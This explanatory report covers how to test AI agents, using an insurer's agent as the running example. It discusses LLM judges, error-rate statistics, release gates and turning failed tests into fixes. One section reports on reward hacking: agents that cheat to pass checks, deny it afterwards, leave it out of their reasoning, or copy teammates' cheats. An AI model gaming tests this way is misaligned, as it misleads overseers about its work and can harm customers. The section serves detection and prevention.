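The way the answers are combined also affects how many omissions are caught. Complete notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing fact hardly changed the average. A cut-off on that average caught 7.6% of the omissions at a false alarm rate of 2.1%. When Fox and colleagues instead used the same answers to flag any note that lacked a critical fact, they caught 20.6% of the omissions at the same false alarm rate.

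Anthropic suggests giving partial credit on tasks with several parts. Partial credit helps engineers see progress, but the insurer shouldn't average it into a release decision, because a reply that gives four of five required facts but leaves out the exclusion isn't 80% right.

The second method puts the listing and checking into a single prompt. It worked poorly until the researchers gave the model more room to reason. The table compares both methods with the best of the eight ordinary designs, first on the constructed notes and then on 261 real notes from commercial products:

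| Method | Omissions caught | False alarms | Omissions caught, real notes | False alarms, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Separate check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Listing and checking in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

The separate checks cost about $0.45 a note and identify the missing fact, while the single prompt costs about $0.05 but returns only a score. Both did better on critical omissions, with the separate checks catching 39.7% and the single prompt 58.9%. Both almost always failed when the note repeated the missing fact under another heading. Of 57 such cases, the separate checks caught none and the single prompt caught four. The separate checks were also poor at finding false additions, because these don't reduce the number of listed facts present, so anyone using the checks needs another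 judge for false additions.

On real notes, both methods raised far more flags, correct and false alike. Real notes are less complete than the constructed ones, and some of the "false" alarms may be omissions that the human and automated checks used to label the notes had missed. The single prompt caught 32.2% at a false alarm rate of 5.2% after Fox and colleagues reset its cut-off for real notes. They also gave a physician ten notes on which the separate checks and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without revealing which method had produced which verdict. The physician agreed with the separate checks on all ten, but was a co-author who had helped design the study.

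The insurer's test suite has an advantage over this experiment because its cases already list what a correct reply must contain. For "Slow leak", the judge would check separately for the 14-day limit, section 9 and the offer of a review. With a short list written by experts, the judge would probably catch more than 37% of omissions, though Fox and colleagues didn't test such a list. The insurer loses this advantage when it uses the judge on live replies, because nobody has written a list for them.

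### Combining different judges

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a November benchmark in which AI systems looked for 100 errors spread across ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

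Running the same model three times found no additional errors, and Fox and colleagues similarly gained little from running a judge eight times. So if the insurer pays for a second judge, it should probably use a model from another developer. Newer models have come out since Litvak's runs in March and June, so the overlap between systems is more informative than their ranking.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and there could be many. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many of those about other matters were right. False alarms also add up when judges work together. If two judges each wrongly flag 6.2% of good replies and their mistakes are unrelated, about 12% of good replies will get a flag from at least one judge.

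### Judges that reject correct work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with LLM judges that differs from the common worry that they will believe an agent's confident account of its own work. The study gave five LLM overseers 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant to meet several criteria. Half the recommendations were correct and half broke one criterion. Whenever a recommendation was wrong, the evidence included a customer review that revealed the error.

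The overseer models caught 99–100% of the errors, however thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its answer. But they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when the assistant didn't describe its work, and 60% when it described its work in detail. Qwen3-Next was the worst, with its rejection rate for correct recommendations rising from 58% to 96%. The rates for two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%.

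About 60% of the wrong rejections came with the explanation that the overseer couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. The reviews had no labels, so a careful person might have refused too. When the researchers labelled each review, this explanation disappeared and Qwen3-Next's rejection rate with the most elaborate account fell from 96% to 65%. The three models that weren't Claude still rejected more often as the account became more detailed. Some overseers seemed to treat any criterion that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

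Stated confidence wouldn't help filter out these rejections. Qwen3-Next's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

The tasks were narrow, and the high catch rate applies only to errors that the visible evidence contradicts. A judge like this could still block a good agent. If the insurer's agent is right in 99% of trials and the judge rejects 22% of correct work, the agent will score about 77%.

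The insurer can reduce the problem by labelling every policy extract with its customer and section, and by not showing the judge the agent's own account of what it did. Anthropic also suggests using a separate judge for each quality, such as accuracy or tone, and letting a judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information. The insurer can then send those cases to a person instead of counting them as failures.

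### Correcting for an imperfect judge

If the insurer knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the agent's true error rate from the share of replies the judge flags. Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect medical tests. The flagged replies consist of the bad ones that the judge catches and the good ones that it flags by mistake:

F = e × c + (1 − e) × f

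Here F is the share of replies flagged, e is the true error rate, c is the judge's catch rate and f is its false alarm rate. Subtracting f from both sides gives F − f = e × (c − f), and therefore:

e = (F − f) / (c − f)

Suppose the judge flags 8% of replies and, like the single-prompt method, catches 36.9% of wrong replies and falsely flags 6.2% of correct ones. The true error rate is then (8 − 6.2) / (36.9 − 6.2), or about 5.9%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 59 would be wrong. The judge would catch 22 of them, miss 37 and falsely flag 58 correct replies.

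The 5.9% estimate is very uncertain because Fox and colleagues measured the false alarm rate on only 112 complete notes, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 12.3%. With a false alarm rate of 3.1%, the formula gives an error rate of 14.5%. With 8% it gives zero, and above that it gives a negative number, which is impossible. The judge could therefore flag 8% of replies from an agent that makes no errors. Uncertainty about the catch rate matters much less, since its interval of 31.5% to 42.5% only moves the estimate between 7.1% and 5.0%.

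Sampling adds more uncertainty. With 400 replies, the flagged rate has a margin of about 2.7 points either way, which dividing by 0.307 widens to nearly 9 points. With 10,000 replies, the margin after division is about 1.7 points.

This is a serious problem for an insurer whose agent errs on about 1% of requests, because the judge would flag 6.2% of replies from a perfect agent and 6.5% from this one. To estimate the error rate to within one percentage point, the insurer would have to measure the judge's false alarm rate on more than 20,000 replies known to be correct, even if it knew everything else exactly. If the false alarm rate were 0.5%, about 1,400 replies would be enough. When errors are rare, reducing false alarms therefore improves the estimate more than catching a few more errors does.

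The formula also assumes that the judge is as accurate on the insurer's replies as on the notes used to measure it. That assumption fails on Fox's real notes. The single prompt flagged about 58% of them, and with the rates from the constructed notes, the formula would give an error rate of 168%. In fact, 33% of the notes in that sample had a verified omission. A rate above 100% is obviously wrong, but a smaller mismatch could produce a wrong answer that looks believable.

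The insurer should therefore measure both rates by having experts check a sample of its own replies against the policy. They need to check unflagged replies as well as flagged ones to find out what the judge misses. The sample should also have a realistic mix of errors, because a judge that catches most wrong deductibles may catch very few missing exclusions.

### Work that passes but isn't good enough

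A grader can apply its pass conditions correctly and still accept work that nobody would want to use. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) measured this for software. SWE-bench Verified runs tests on agents' solutions to real problems from open-source projects. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written solutions. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

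In a METR study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of a sample of human solutions that the projects had already adopted, so METR measured the agents' acceptance rate against that 68%. On average, it was still about 24 percentage points below their test score.

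Some of the rejected solutions were only verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others passed every test but broke different parts of the software or didn't fix the original problem. For an insurer, errors like these are more worrying than bad phrasing, because a polite but false reply about coverage can cost a customer thousands of dollars.

The agents in the study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review, so the study doesn't show that agents were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, so models may have been trained on its problems or answers. Some newer evidence comes from Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), a software vendor's account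 of a June benchmark that measures whether maintainers would accept the work. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. Those tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the figure is weak evidence of how well models do ordinary work.

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests from open-source projects often check for one particular change rather than for any valid solution. Wrongly rejected solutions were rare in METR's study, where maintainers reviewed solutions to 27 problems that had failed the tests and found a valid solution to only one problem.

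METR's 68% also casts doubt on human approval as the true standard, because the maintainers rejected almost a third of the work that their own projects had accepted. Still, the insurer could usefully run a similar exercise, in which staff read a random sample of passing replies, without knowing who wrote them, and decide whether they would send each one. If they would send only 90% of them, a 98% pass rate means that about 88% of all replies are good enough. Their reasons for rejecting the others would show which conditions the tests lack.

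### Agents that cheat

An agent may also pass by finding a way around the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If a test checks only that a complaint is marked "resolved", an agent can pass by closing it without helping the customer.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store would have passed a test that measured only free space, even though it deleted a large file that another team was still using.

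These scenarios aren't a sample of any organisation's work, so the insurer can't subtract 8 points from the score of an agent built on Gemini 4 Neon. But the differences are large enough that when two agents get the same score, that score is better evidence of good work from the one that rarely cheats.

The UK's AI Security Institute found in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests. The models didn't reliably admit this when asked afterwards, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. The institute reads transcripts by hand before publishing scores, with help from an LLM monitor that may miss cases.

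*Why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. The post treats this correlation as weak evidence that cheating and hallucination have a common cause.

Cheating can also spread between agents that work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If the insurer's agents share a record of past attempts, engineers should therefore remove the cheats rather than just mark them as failures.

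Some cheating is easy to prevent. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that looked up benchmark answers online or found the solution in later versions of a project. An insurer can block internet access during tests and keep the answer key where the agent can't reach it. It can also include a few tasks that no honest agent could pass, so that any pass means either the agent cheated or the grader is broken. NIST attributes this approach to researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic.

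*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) contains tasks with planted shortcuts, and software can automatically detect when an agent uses one, so no person or LLM judge has to recognise cheating in a long transcript. The insurer could leave a file of fake refund answers in the practice system and record which agents open it. If the amounts in the file are wrong, an agent that copies them will also fail the test. This method detects only the use of planted shortcuts.

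## What an accuracy threshold proves

Suppose the insurer has good test cases and reliable graders, and its agent passes 490 of 500 cases. Its 98% score meets the threshold, but that score only estimates how often the agent will handle new requests correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from roughly 96.4% to 99.0%. Over 10,000 requests a month, the agent might make from 100 to 360 errors.

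An agent whose true accuracy is below the threshold can therefore pass by luck. One that errs on 3% of requests would still get at least 490 of 500 cases right about 11% of the time. The insurer could instead demand 95% confidence that the agent errs on less than 2% of requests, but the test would then need about 1,000 cases to give an agent that errs on 1% an 80% chance of passing.

### When no case fails

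If an agent errs on a share p of requests, its chance of passing n cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. To rule out an error rate with 95% confidence, the insurer needs enough clean cases to push that chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

For an error rate of 1%, this takes 299 cases, and for 0.1% it takes 2,995. Dividing 3 by the error rate gives nearly the same number. A clean run of 50 cases rules out only error rates above 5.8%. The usual textbook formula would give those 50 cases a margin of error of zero, which is wrong. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research that found intervals from this formula unreliable for tests of a few hundred cases or fewer, so the insurer should use an exact method.

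Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to tests designed to provoke harmful output. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of one common benchmark, is good evidence against a harm rate of 1%. But it is almost no help in distinguishing a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, because a model with the higher rate would get a clean result about 77% as often as a model with the lower one. Kaur concludes that tests of a practical size can be used to certify low rates for common harms, but not for harms that are already very rare.

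Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would take about three billion clean runs to show a failure rate of one in a billion. The number falls if engineers can prove that some inputs are safe. Suppose the insurer wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of requests end in a wrong payment. Refunds make up 1,600 of its 10,000 monthly requests, and its software could block the agent from making payments on all the others. The insurer would then have to show an error rate below 0.625% among refund requests, which takes 478 clean cases instead of 2,995.

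### Cases that aren't independent

These calculations assume that the cases are independent and come from the same mix as real requests. The insurer's suite deliberately uses a different mix, so 490 passes out of 500 don't directly estimate the error rate in use. Weighting the score by type of request would give that estimate, but usually with a wider interval. It may be simpler to estimate the error rate from a separate random sample of recent requests.

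Independence fails when several cases share a situation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a standard correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of cases per situation. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if cases based on the same situation are no more alike in their results than any others, and 1 if they always pass or fail together. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

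If the insurer wrote its 500 cases as ten variations on each of 50 situations, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 500 cases then provide as much information as about 91 independent ones, and the interval around 98% runs from roughly 92% to almost 100%.

Treating every turn of conversation as independent can make a monitoring system useless. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared halves of an agent's records that had no real difference between them. A test that assumed independence raised at least one false alarm in 98% of comparisons, because a few heavy users could shift the results. After calibration, the false alarm rate across seven measures was 4.5%. The problem seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report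 standard errors 40–60% too small.

### Passing once and passing every time

Anthropic describes two ways to score repeated trials of the same case. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of trials, its pass@3 is about 98% and its pass^3 is about 42%.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can discard bad attempts. It doesn't suit refunds, because the first attempt may already have paid the wrong account.

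If an agent has a 2% chance of failure on every attempt at every case, it has about an 82% chance of passing a given case ten times in a row (0.98^10 ≈ 0.817). If it instead always fails 2% of the cases and always passes the rest, its pass^10, the average chance of passing a case ten times in a row, is still 98%. Its success rate on single trials is 98% either way, so comparing that rate with pass^10 can help engineers work out whether errors come from particular situations or could happen anywhere.

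Real agents fall between these extremes. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), an inexpensive model succeeded in 29.6% of trials and had a pass^5 of 8.0%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been only 0.2%, so it must have been reliable on a few tasks. When the researchers added programs that checked its actions against written policy, its success rate rose to 42.0% and its pass^5 more than tripled, to 26.0%.

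Running 100 test cases five times each shows how consistent the agent is on those 100, but it isn't equivalent to testing 500 different requests.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose the current version of the insurer's agent passes 480 of the 500 cases and a new version passes 490. If each version had run on a different set of cases, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Running both on the same cases lets the insurer look only at the cases where their results differ, which removes most of the noise from some cases being harder than others. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), controlled comparisons like this can detect differences several times smaller.

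For results that are either pass or fail, the usual method is McNemar's test, which Yang Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends for release decisions:

(|fixed − broken| − 1)² / (fixed + broken)

McNemar's test compares two versions run on the same cases by calculating (|fixed − broken| − 1)² / (fixed + broken), where "fixed" is the number of cases that only the new version passes and "broken" is the number that only the old version passes. If the versions were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. Suppose the old version passes 480 cases and the new one passes 490. If the new version fixed 12 cases and broke 2, the result is 5.8, which is fairly strong evidence of an improvement. If it fixed 20 and broke 10, the result is only 2.7. Engineers should read the broken cases either way, because one of them may be a wrong payment.

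Many release gates just compare the new version's pass rate with the old one's. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, simulated a gate that promotes a new version if its score is no more than three points below the old one's. When the new version was really five points worse, the gate still promoted it 29–42% of the time, with test suites of 20 to 200 cases. A stricter gate, which estimated the probability of a serious decline, reduced this to 22–35%. But it also held back 24–49% of unchanged versions, either blocking them or sending them to a person.

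The improvement is modest, and a more sophisticated rule can't do much better with so few cases. The simulation also generated the two versions' results separately, so it doesn't capture any benefit from running both on the same cases.

### Re-running until the gate opens

An agent that errs on 3% of requests has about an 11% chance of passing the insurer's 500-case test. If it fails and the engineers retest it unchanged on fresh cases, it has another 11% chance. Its chance of passing at least once is 46% in five runs and 70% in ten. If the engineers reuse the same cases, the chance grows more slowly, because the agent will fail some of them on every run.

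Checking the results as they arrive creates a similar problem, because engineers can stop when the results happen to look good. Chettupalli and Dingari (2026), in *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps*, simulated tests of agent "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent reads when a task calls for them. The tests were meant to approve a useless skill no more than 5% of the time, but repeating a standard test after every new case approved useless skills 20–34.5% of the time. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026), repeated checks with McNemar's test raised the rate of false promotions of robot-control software to 16.1%.

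Resubmission makes a test unreliable even if it is valid for a single attempt. A useless skill submitted 20 times had a 42.4% chance of approval under such a test. The chance was 98.1% when the testers also kept rechecking a 95% interval during each attempt.

The simplest solution is to fix the number of cases in advance and look at the result once. Chettupalli and Dingari use a method that also allows early stopping. The tester starts with an imaginary $1 and, before each case, bets on the skill at odds that would be fair if the skill were useless. If the skill is useless, the tester can't expect to make money, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore approve the skill as soon as the total reaches $20, however often anyone has looked at the results.

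Allowing a test to stop early increases the average number of cases it needs, mainly for bad candidates. For a skill that raised the pass rate by ten points, the betting method averaged 148 cases, compared with 137 for a fixed test with the same 80% chance of approving the skill. For a useless skill, the betting method averaged 227 cases.

To deal with resubmission, Chettupalli and Dingari divide the permitted chance of a false pass among attempts. The insurer might allow 2.5% on the first attempt, 1.25% on the second and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. In their simulation, this cut the useless skill's chance of approval over 20 attempts from 42.4% to 2.4%. The method works only if the insurer records every run, including the failures.

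No statistical method helps if the insurer compares a new version's score with an outdated score for the old one. When the simulated model had improved since the baseline run, every method attributed the improvement to the useless skill, which passed 65–99% of the time. The insurer should run both versions in the same period, even if it already has last month's results for the old one.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

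The statistics discussed so far can show whether an agent meets a threshold, but not what the threshold should be. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats the choice of an acceptable failure rate as a value judgement that regulators should make publicly, before any testing. An organisation can make its own judgement more explicit by starting from the consequences of an error.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model, published in October, of when it stops being worthwhile to check AI drafts. It uses four quantities:

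- q is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average time, in minutes, that a reviewer takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds.
- c is the cost of an error that escapes, in minutes of later work.

If a draft contains an error, a reviewer has roughly a 1/κ chance of finding it in the first minute. Finding it saves c − R minutes, because someone spends R minutes on a repair instead of c minutes on the consequences. Only a share q of drafts contain an error, so the first minute of checking saves about q × (c − R) / κ minutes on average. That must be more than the one minute it costs, which means checking pays only if:

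q > κ / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, but 600 minutes to repair if it is missed. The threshold is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's error rate is below 0.85%, the organisation must audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

Above the threshold, each extra minute of checking is worth less than the one before, because the reviewer has probably already found any error. The best checking time is κ × ln(q / threshold), or about nine minutes if 5% of drafts are wrong. A reviewer who follows this rule misses errors in 0.85% of drafts, whatever the agent's error rate above the threshold. In this model, a better agent saves review time but doesn't reduce the errors that reach customers until its error rate falls below 0.85%.

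The table applies the formula to three kinds of error at the insurer. Each error takes the same 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and the later costs are invented.

| Error | Later cost | Checking stops paying below | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slightly wrong refund | 1 hour | 10% | 29 |
| A wrong deductible | 10 hours | 0.85% | 352 |
| A false promise of cover | 100 hours | 0.083% | 3,588 |

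The model assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters and that repaired drafts are sound. It also assumes that the reviewer knows the true error rate and tries to minimise total time, including time lost later to escaped errors. Finally, it assumes that the reviewer checks for the whole planned time, even after finding an error. Dropping this last assumption changes little, since the share of escaped errors stays between 0.60% and 0.84% for agents that err on 2–30% of drafts.

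The assumption about how people find errors matters more. In the model, the chance of finding an error rises along a fixed curve toward 100% as the reviewer keeps looking. But some of Dong's experts missed the DNA error because they didn't know the subject, and more time probably wouldn't have helped them. If the insurer's reviewers can only ever find 30% of errors, each minute of checking finds fewer errors and the threshold rises from 0.85% to 2.8%. An audit of 352 drafts that finds no errors would also show only that the error rate is below about 2.8%.

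An organisation shouldn't use Lijo's threshold on its own to decide whether to deploy an agent. The threshold shows when checking isn't worth the time, which can happen because the agent is good or because the reviewers are bad. If the error rate is 2% and each error causes 600 minutes of later work, an unreviewed draft causes 12 minutes of later work on average. The agent is worth using without review only if it saves more than 12 minutes per draft, after allowing for the errors that staff would have made themselves.

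When the error rate is uncertain, caution is the better choice under this model. With Lijo's numbers, a reviewer loses 33.5 minutes per draft by believing that a very error-prone agent is ten times as reliable as it is, but only about 7 minutes by believing that it is ten times less reliable than it is.

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers rather than humans. A reviewer that was told 3% of drafts were wrong, when 30% were, let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. A reviewer that was told the true rate let none through. But the reviewers nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that checking rises gradually with the error rate.

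### A release gate over 38 runs

Maiorano reports how a gate with fixed thresholds worked on the marketing assistant described earlier. The gate's output was "promote", "hold" (for engineers to decide) or, if any measure fell below 70% of its threshold, "rollback".

| Measure | Threshold | Rollback below | Worst result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 80% | 56% | 91.5% |
| Research conversations that kept their context | 90% | 63% | 100% |
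| Time within which 95% of replies arrived | 15 seconds | – | 14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | 95% | 66.5% | 96% |
| Answers that cited a source when they needed one | 80% | 56% | 50% |

The gate promoted 36 runs, held none and rolled back the first two runs of the study. Those two runs completed all of their tasks, but only half of their answers that needed a source cited one.

After the second run, the gate never blocked anything, and four of its five measures never affected a decision. The later versions may all have been good, or the thresholds may have been too loose to catch a smaller decline. The study can't settle this, because the assistant had no outside customers whose experience could show which promoted versions were bad.

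Maiorano also compared the gate's verdicts on 60 individual cases with those of an LLM judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. (This kappa is unrelated to Lijo's κ.) Part of the disagreement is harmless, because the judge saw only the text of the replies. The gate failed 20 cases, 16 for slow replies and four for faults such as sending the request to the wrong component, and the judge accepted 13 of those 20.

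The other disagreements are more worrying. The judge rejected nine of the 40 cases the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features and replies that broke off early. Maiorano reasonably presents this as evidence that the two methods complement each other, but if the judge was right, more than a fifth of those passes were bad answers. Two human evaluators didn't clearly support either the gate or the judge. Their agreement with the gate, measured by kappa, was 0.17 and 0.00, and their agreement with each other was only 0.36.

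### Thresholds below the usual score

Maiorano's threshold for completed tasks was so far below the assistant's usual 92–95% that a version could drop from 95% to 81%, failing almost four times as many tasks, without triggering even a hold. At the insurer, an agent that usually scores 99% could double its errors from 100 to 200 a month and still meet a 98% threshold.

It makes sense to set the threshold somewhat below the usual score, because a threshold equal to that score would block about half of all unchanged versions by chance. But a single number can't both allow for chance and catch a decline. The insurer could instead set a fixed minimum based on what errors cost, and also compare each new version with the current one on the same cases. Anthropic similarly distinguishes tests of new abilities, which should start with low scores, from regression tests, which should pass nearly 100%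 of the time so that any fall suggests something has broken.

Vendors' suggested thresholds warrant caution. Salesforce's *Is Your Agent Production-Ready?* recommends a pass rate near 100% for steps with one right answer, such as choosing the correct action, and suggests that 70–85% may be acceptable when an LLM judges the result. Since the judge's checks include hallucinations, an insurer that followed this advice could deploy an agent with problems in 15–30% of its replies. Salesforce's more useful suggestion is to measure how accurately people do the same task and aim to match or exceed that.

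Anyone setting a threshold also has to decide whether a model passes when the test result is inconclusive. *Building Deployment Gates for LLMs and AI Agents in Financial Services* (De Jesus, 2026) describes a model that scored 81.3% on 150 financial questions, below the 85% needed to pass. The confidence interval around that score runs from about 74% to 87%, so the model's true accuracy might have been above 85%. Blocking it was still sensible, because the test hadn't shown that it was good enough. By the same reasoning, a score of 86% shouldn't be enough to pass. For the whole interval to lie above 85%, the model would have to answer about 137 of the 150 questions correctly, or 91%.

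### Severe errors and the average

Suppose the insurer's agent also flags suspected fraud, which accounts for about 20 of its 10,000 monthly requests. If the agent correctly classifies 99% of both fraudulent and honest requests, it will catch nearly all of the frauds but also accuse about 100 honest customers, so five out of six accusations will be false. An agent that never flagged anyone would be 99.8% accurate. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski makes the same point about searching news reports for an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring on a given day. With a 1% error rate, about ten out of eleven alerts would be false.

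An agent can also become more dangerous while its average score rises. Yang Song illustrates this with an invented agent that approves product reviews. After a change to its instructions, it passes 191 of 200 cases, up from 182, mainly because it refers fewer reviews to people unnecessarily. But it approves three reviews that contain someone's personal data, which the old version never did. A gate based only on the average would promote the new version.

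Song's remedy assigns every result to one of five classes, from most to least severe: a prohibited action, a wrong conclusion, an unnecessary refusal or referral, a justified refusal or referral, and a correct result. Each kind of rule then has its own limit. For safety rules, every trial of every case must succeed. For ordinary quality, the example limit is 95%. A limit on unnecessary referrals stops an agent from passing the safety tests by sending everything to a person.

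Other gates use similar limits. De Jesus requires 85% accuracy from an agent that analyses company filings, but 100% compliance with a list of prohibited phrases. In Zeloni's gate, a critical failure such as a leak of personal data blocks the release, regardless of the average score.

When a test allows zero failures, a failure is a good reason to block an agent, but a pass is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Song's example has 20 cases about personal data, with five trials each. An agent that leaks data in 2% of trials would still have about a 13% chance of passing all 100. Similarly, an agent that passes all 50 of the insurer's large-refund cases could still mishandle up to 5.8% of large refunds, or about six a month.

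Strict limits also require a very accurate grader. If a judge wrongly reports a severe failure in 0.5% of good trials, a perfect agent has a 78% chance of at least one false report in 300 trials, and one report is enough to block it. The insurer should detect severe failures with code where it can, and have a person confirm any that an LLM judge reports before the gate rejects the agent.

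## How failing tests lead to new checks and rules

When a gate rejects an agent, engineers know how many cases it failed but not why. Suppose the insurer's agent fails the "Old deductible" case, in which one folder contains both last year's phone policy, with a $500 deductible, and the current one, with a $250 deductible. In three of five trials, the agent tells the customer that the deductible is $500.

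### Finding the first wrong step

In the transcript, the agent confirms the customer's identity, searches for "phone deductible" and gets two documents, both titled "Phone policy". It opens the first, which is last year's, and reads the amount correctly. Its first mistake was relying on a policy without checking its dates. An engineer who read only the reply might think the agent had made the figure up and add an instruction not to invent figures, but that wouldn't prevent this mistake.

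Similar failures can have different causes. Chong and colleagues traced repeated attempts at one airline task. In one attempt, the agent didn't check what kind of ticket the customer already had, so it never cancelled the old flight and the final payment was wrong. In another, it invented a price of $2,613, which was higher than the real cost, and this stopped it from making the booking and led to three further errors. Both failures involved payment, but the agent needed to look up the ticket type in the first attempt and needed something to check its arithmetic in the second.

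Engineers who turn a failing test into a new check or rule should read the original record of the agent's session rather than a summary. Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, found that AI-written summaries of their coding agents' sessions shortened or obscured the account of how the agents had made decisions.

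The next step is to name the kind of failure. hamel.dev recommends that a person read 30 to 50 transcripts and take notes before asking an LLM to group them. An LLM might group "app crashes after login" and "login takes too long" as "login issues", although they need different fixes. "Wrong figure" is also too broad, since it covers invented amounts, bad arithmetic and old policies. "Used an expired document" is a better name because it suggests what to change. Suppose the insurer's engineers read 40 failed transcripts and find nine failures of this kind, including some about exclusions and cancellation fees. They should then fix how the agent finds documents, not just how it finds deductibles.

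They change the search tool so that it returns only policies in force, and the agent now passes "Old deductible" five times out of five. This is limited evidence that the problem is fixed, because if the repair had only raised the pass rate from 40% to 80%, the agent would still pass all five trials about a third of the time. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), who test coding agents at Google, recommend in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* running tests in batches and following the pass rate over time, because single runs are too noisy.

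The engineers then run the whole suite again, and a case that used to pass fails. In it, a customer asks which deductible applied to a claim in January. The right answer is $500, but the search tool now hides the policy that contains it. The engineers change the tool again so that it shows the dates of every policy and returns the current one unless the agent asks for another date. Both cases pass, and both stay in the suite as regression tests.

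Mullen and Gunderman would also test the step that went wrong. In their example, an agent gets a question about the weather, and the test checks that it called the web search tool instead of answering from memory. The insurer could check that the agent opened the policy in force on June 10. If this test fails, engineers know which step to examine. But an agent that opens the right policy and misreads it would pass this test, so the insurer still needs the test of the final answer.

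### When a result doesn't point to a repair

The deductible error had a single cause, which was visible in the transcript. But 17 of the 19 practitioners that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap. This finding is a serious objection to the claim that failed tests show what to fix.

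Some results were too vague to act on. One tester told a team that its chatbot seemed patronising, but the team couldn't tell whether to change the chatbot's tone, persona, reply length or conversation order. Other results were precise but had too many possible causes, and one participant asked, "Which dials do I change?" A low score might come from the instructions, the document search, the model, or several of these together.

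Another participant's team scored how well answers matched the retrieved documents, but had no plan for what to do if the score was 0.5. When the participant asked whether they would withdraw the product over bad scores, nobody answered. Better diagnosis wouldn't have solved this problem, because nobody had decided how to respond to a bad score.

The interviews took place in early 2025, and the participants described their own practices, so the 17 out of 19 isn't an estimate of how common the problem is now. The problem is probably less severe for an agent whose test cases have definite answers and whose transcripts record each step, because a finding like "The deductible is $500, from an expired policy" is much easier to act on than a score like "4.6 out of ten".

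van der Maden and colleagues recommend what the more successful teams did. Before building a component, a team can write down its most likely failure, how they would detect it and what they could adjust. One participant's team linked every test to a requirement, so a failed test immediately identified the requirement that the product hadn't met. Experts can explain why an answer is wrong instead of just marking it wrong. And engineers can change one thing at a time, recording its effect and whether they kept it.

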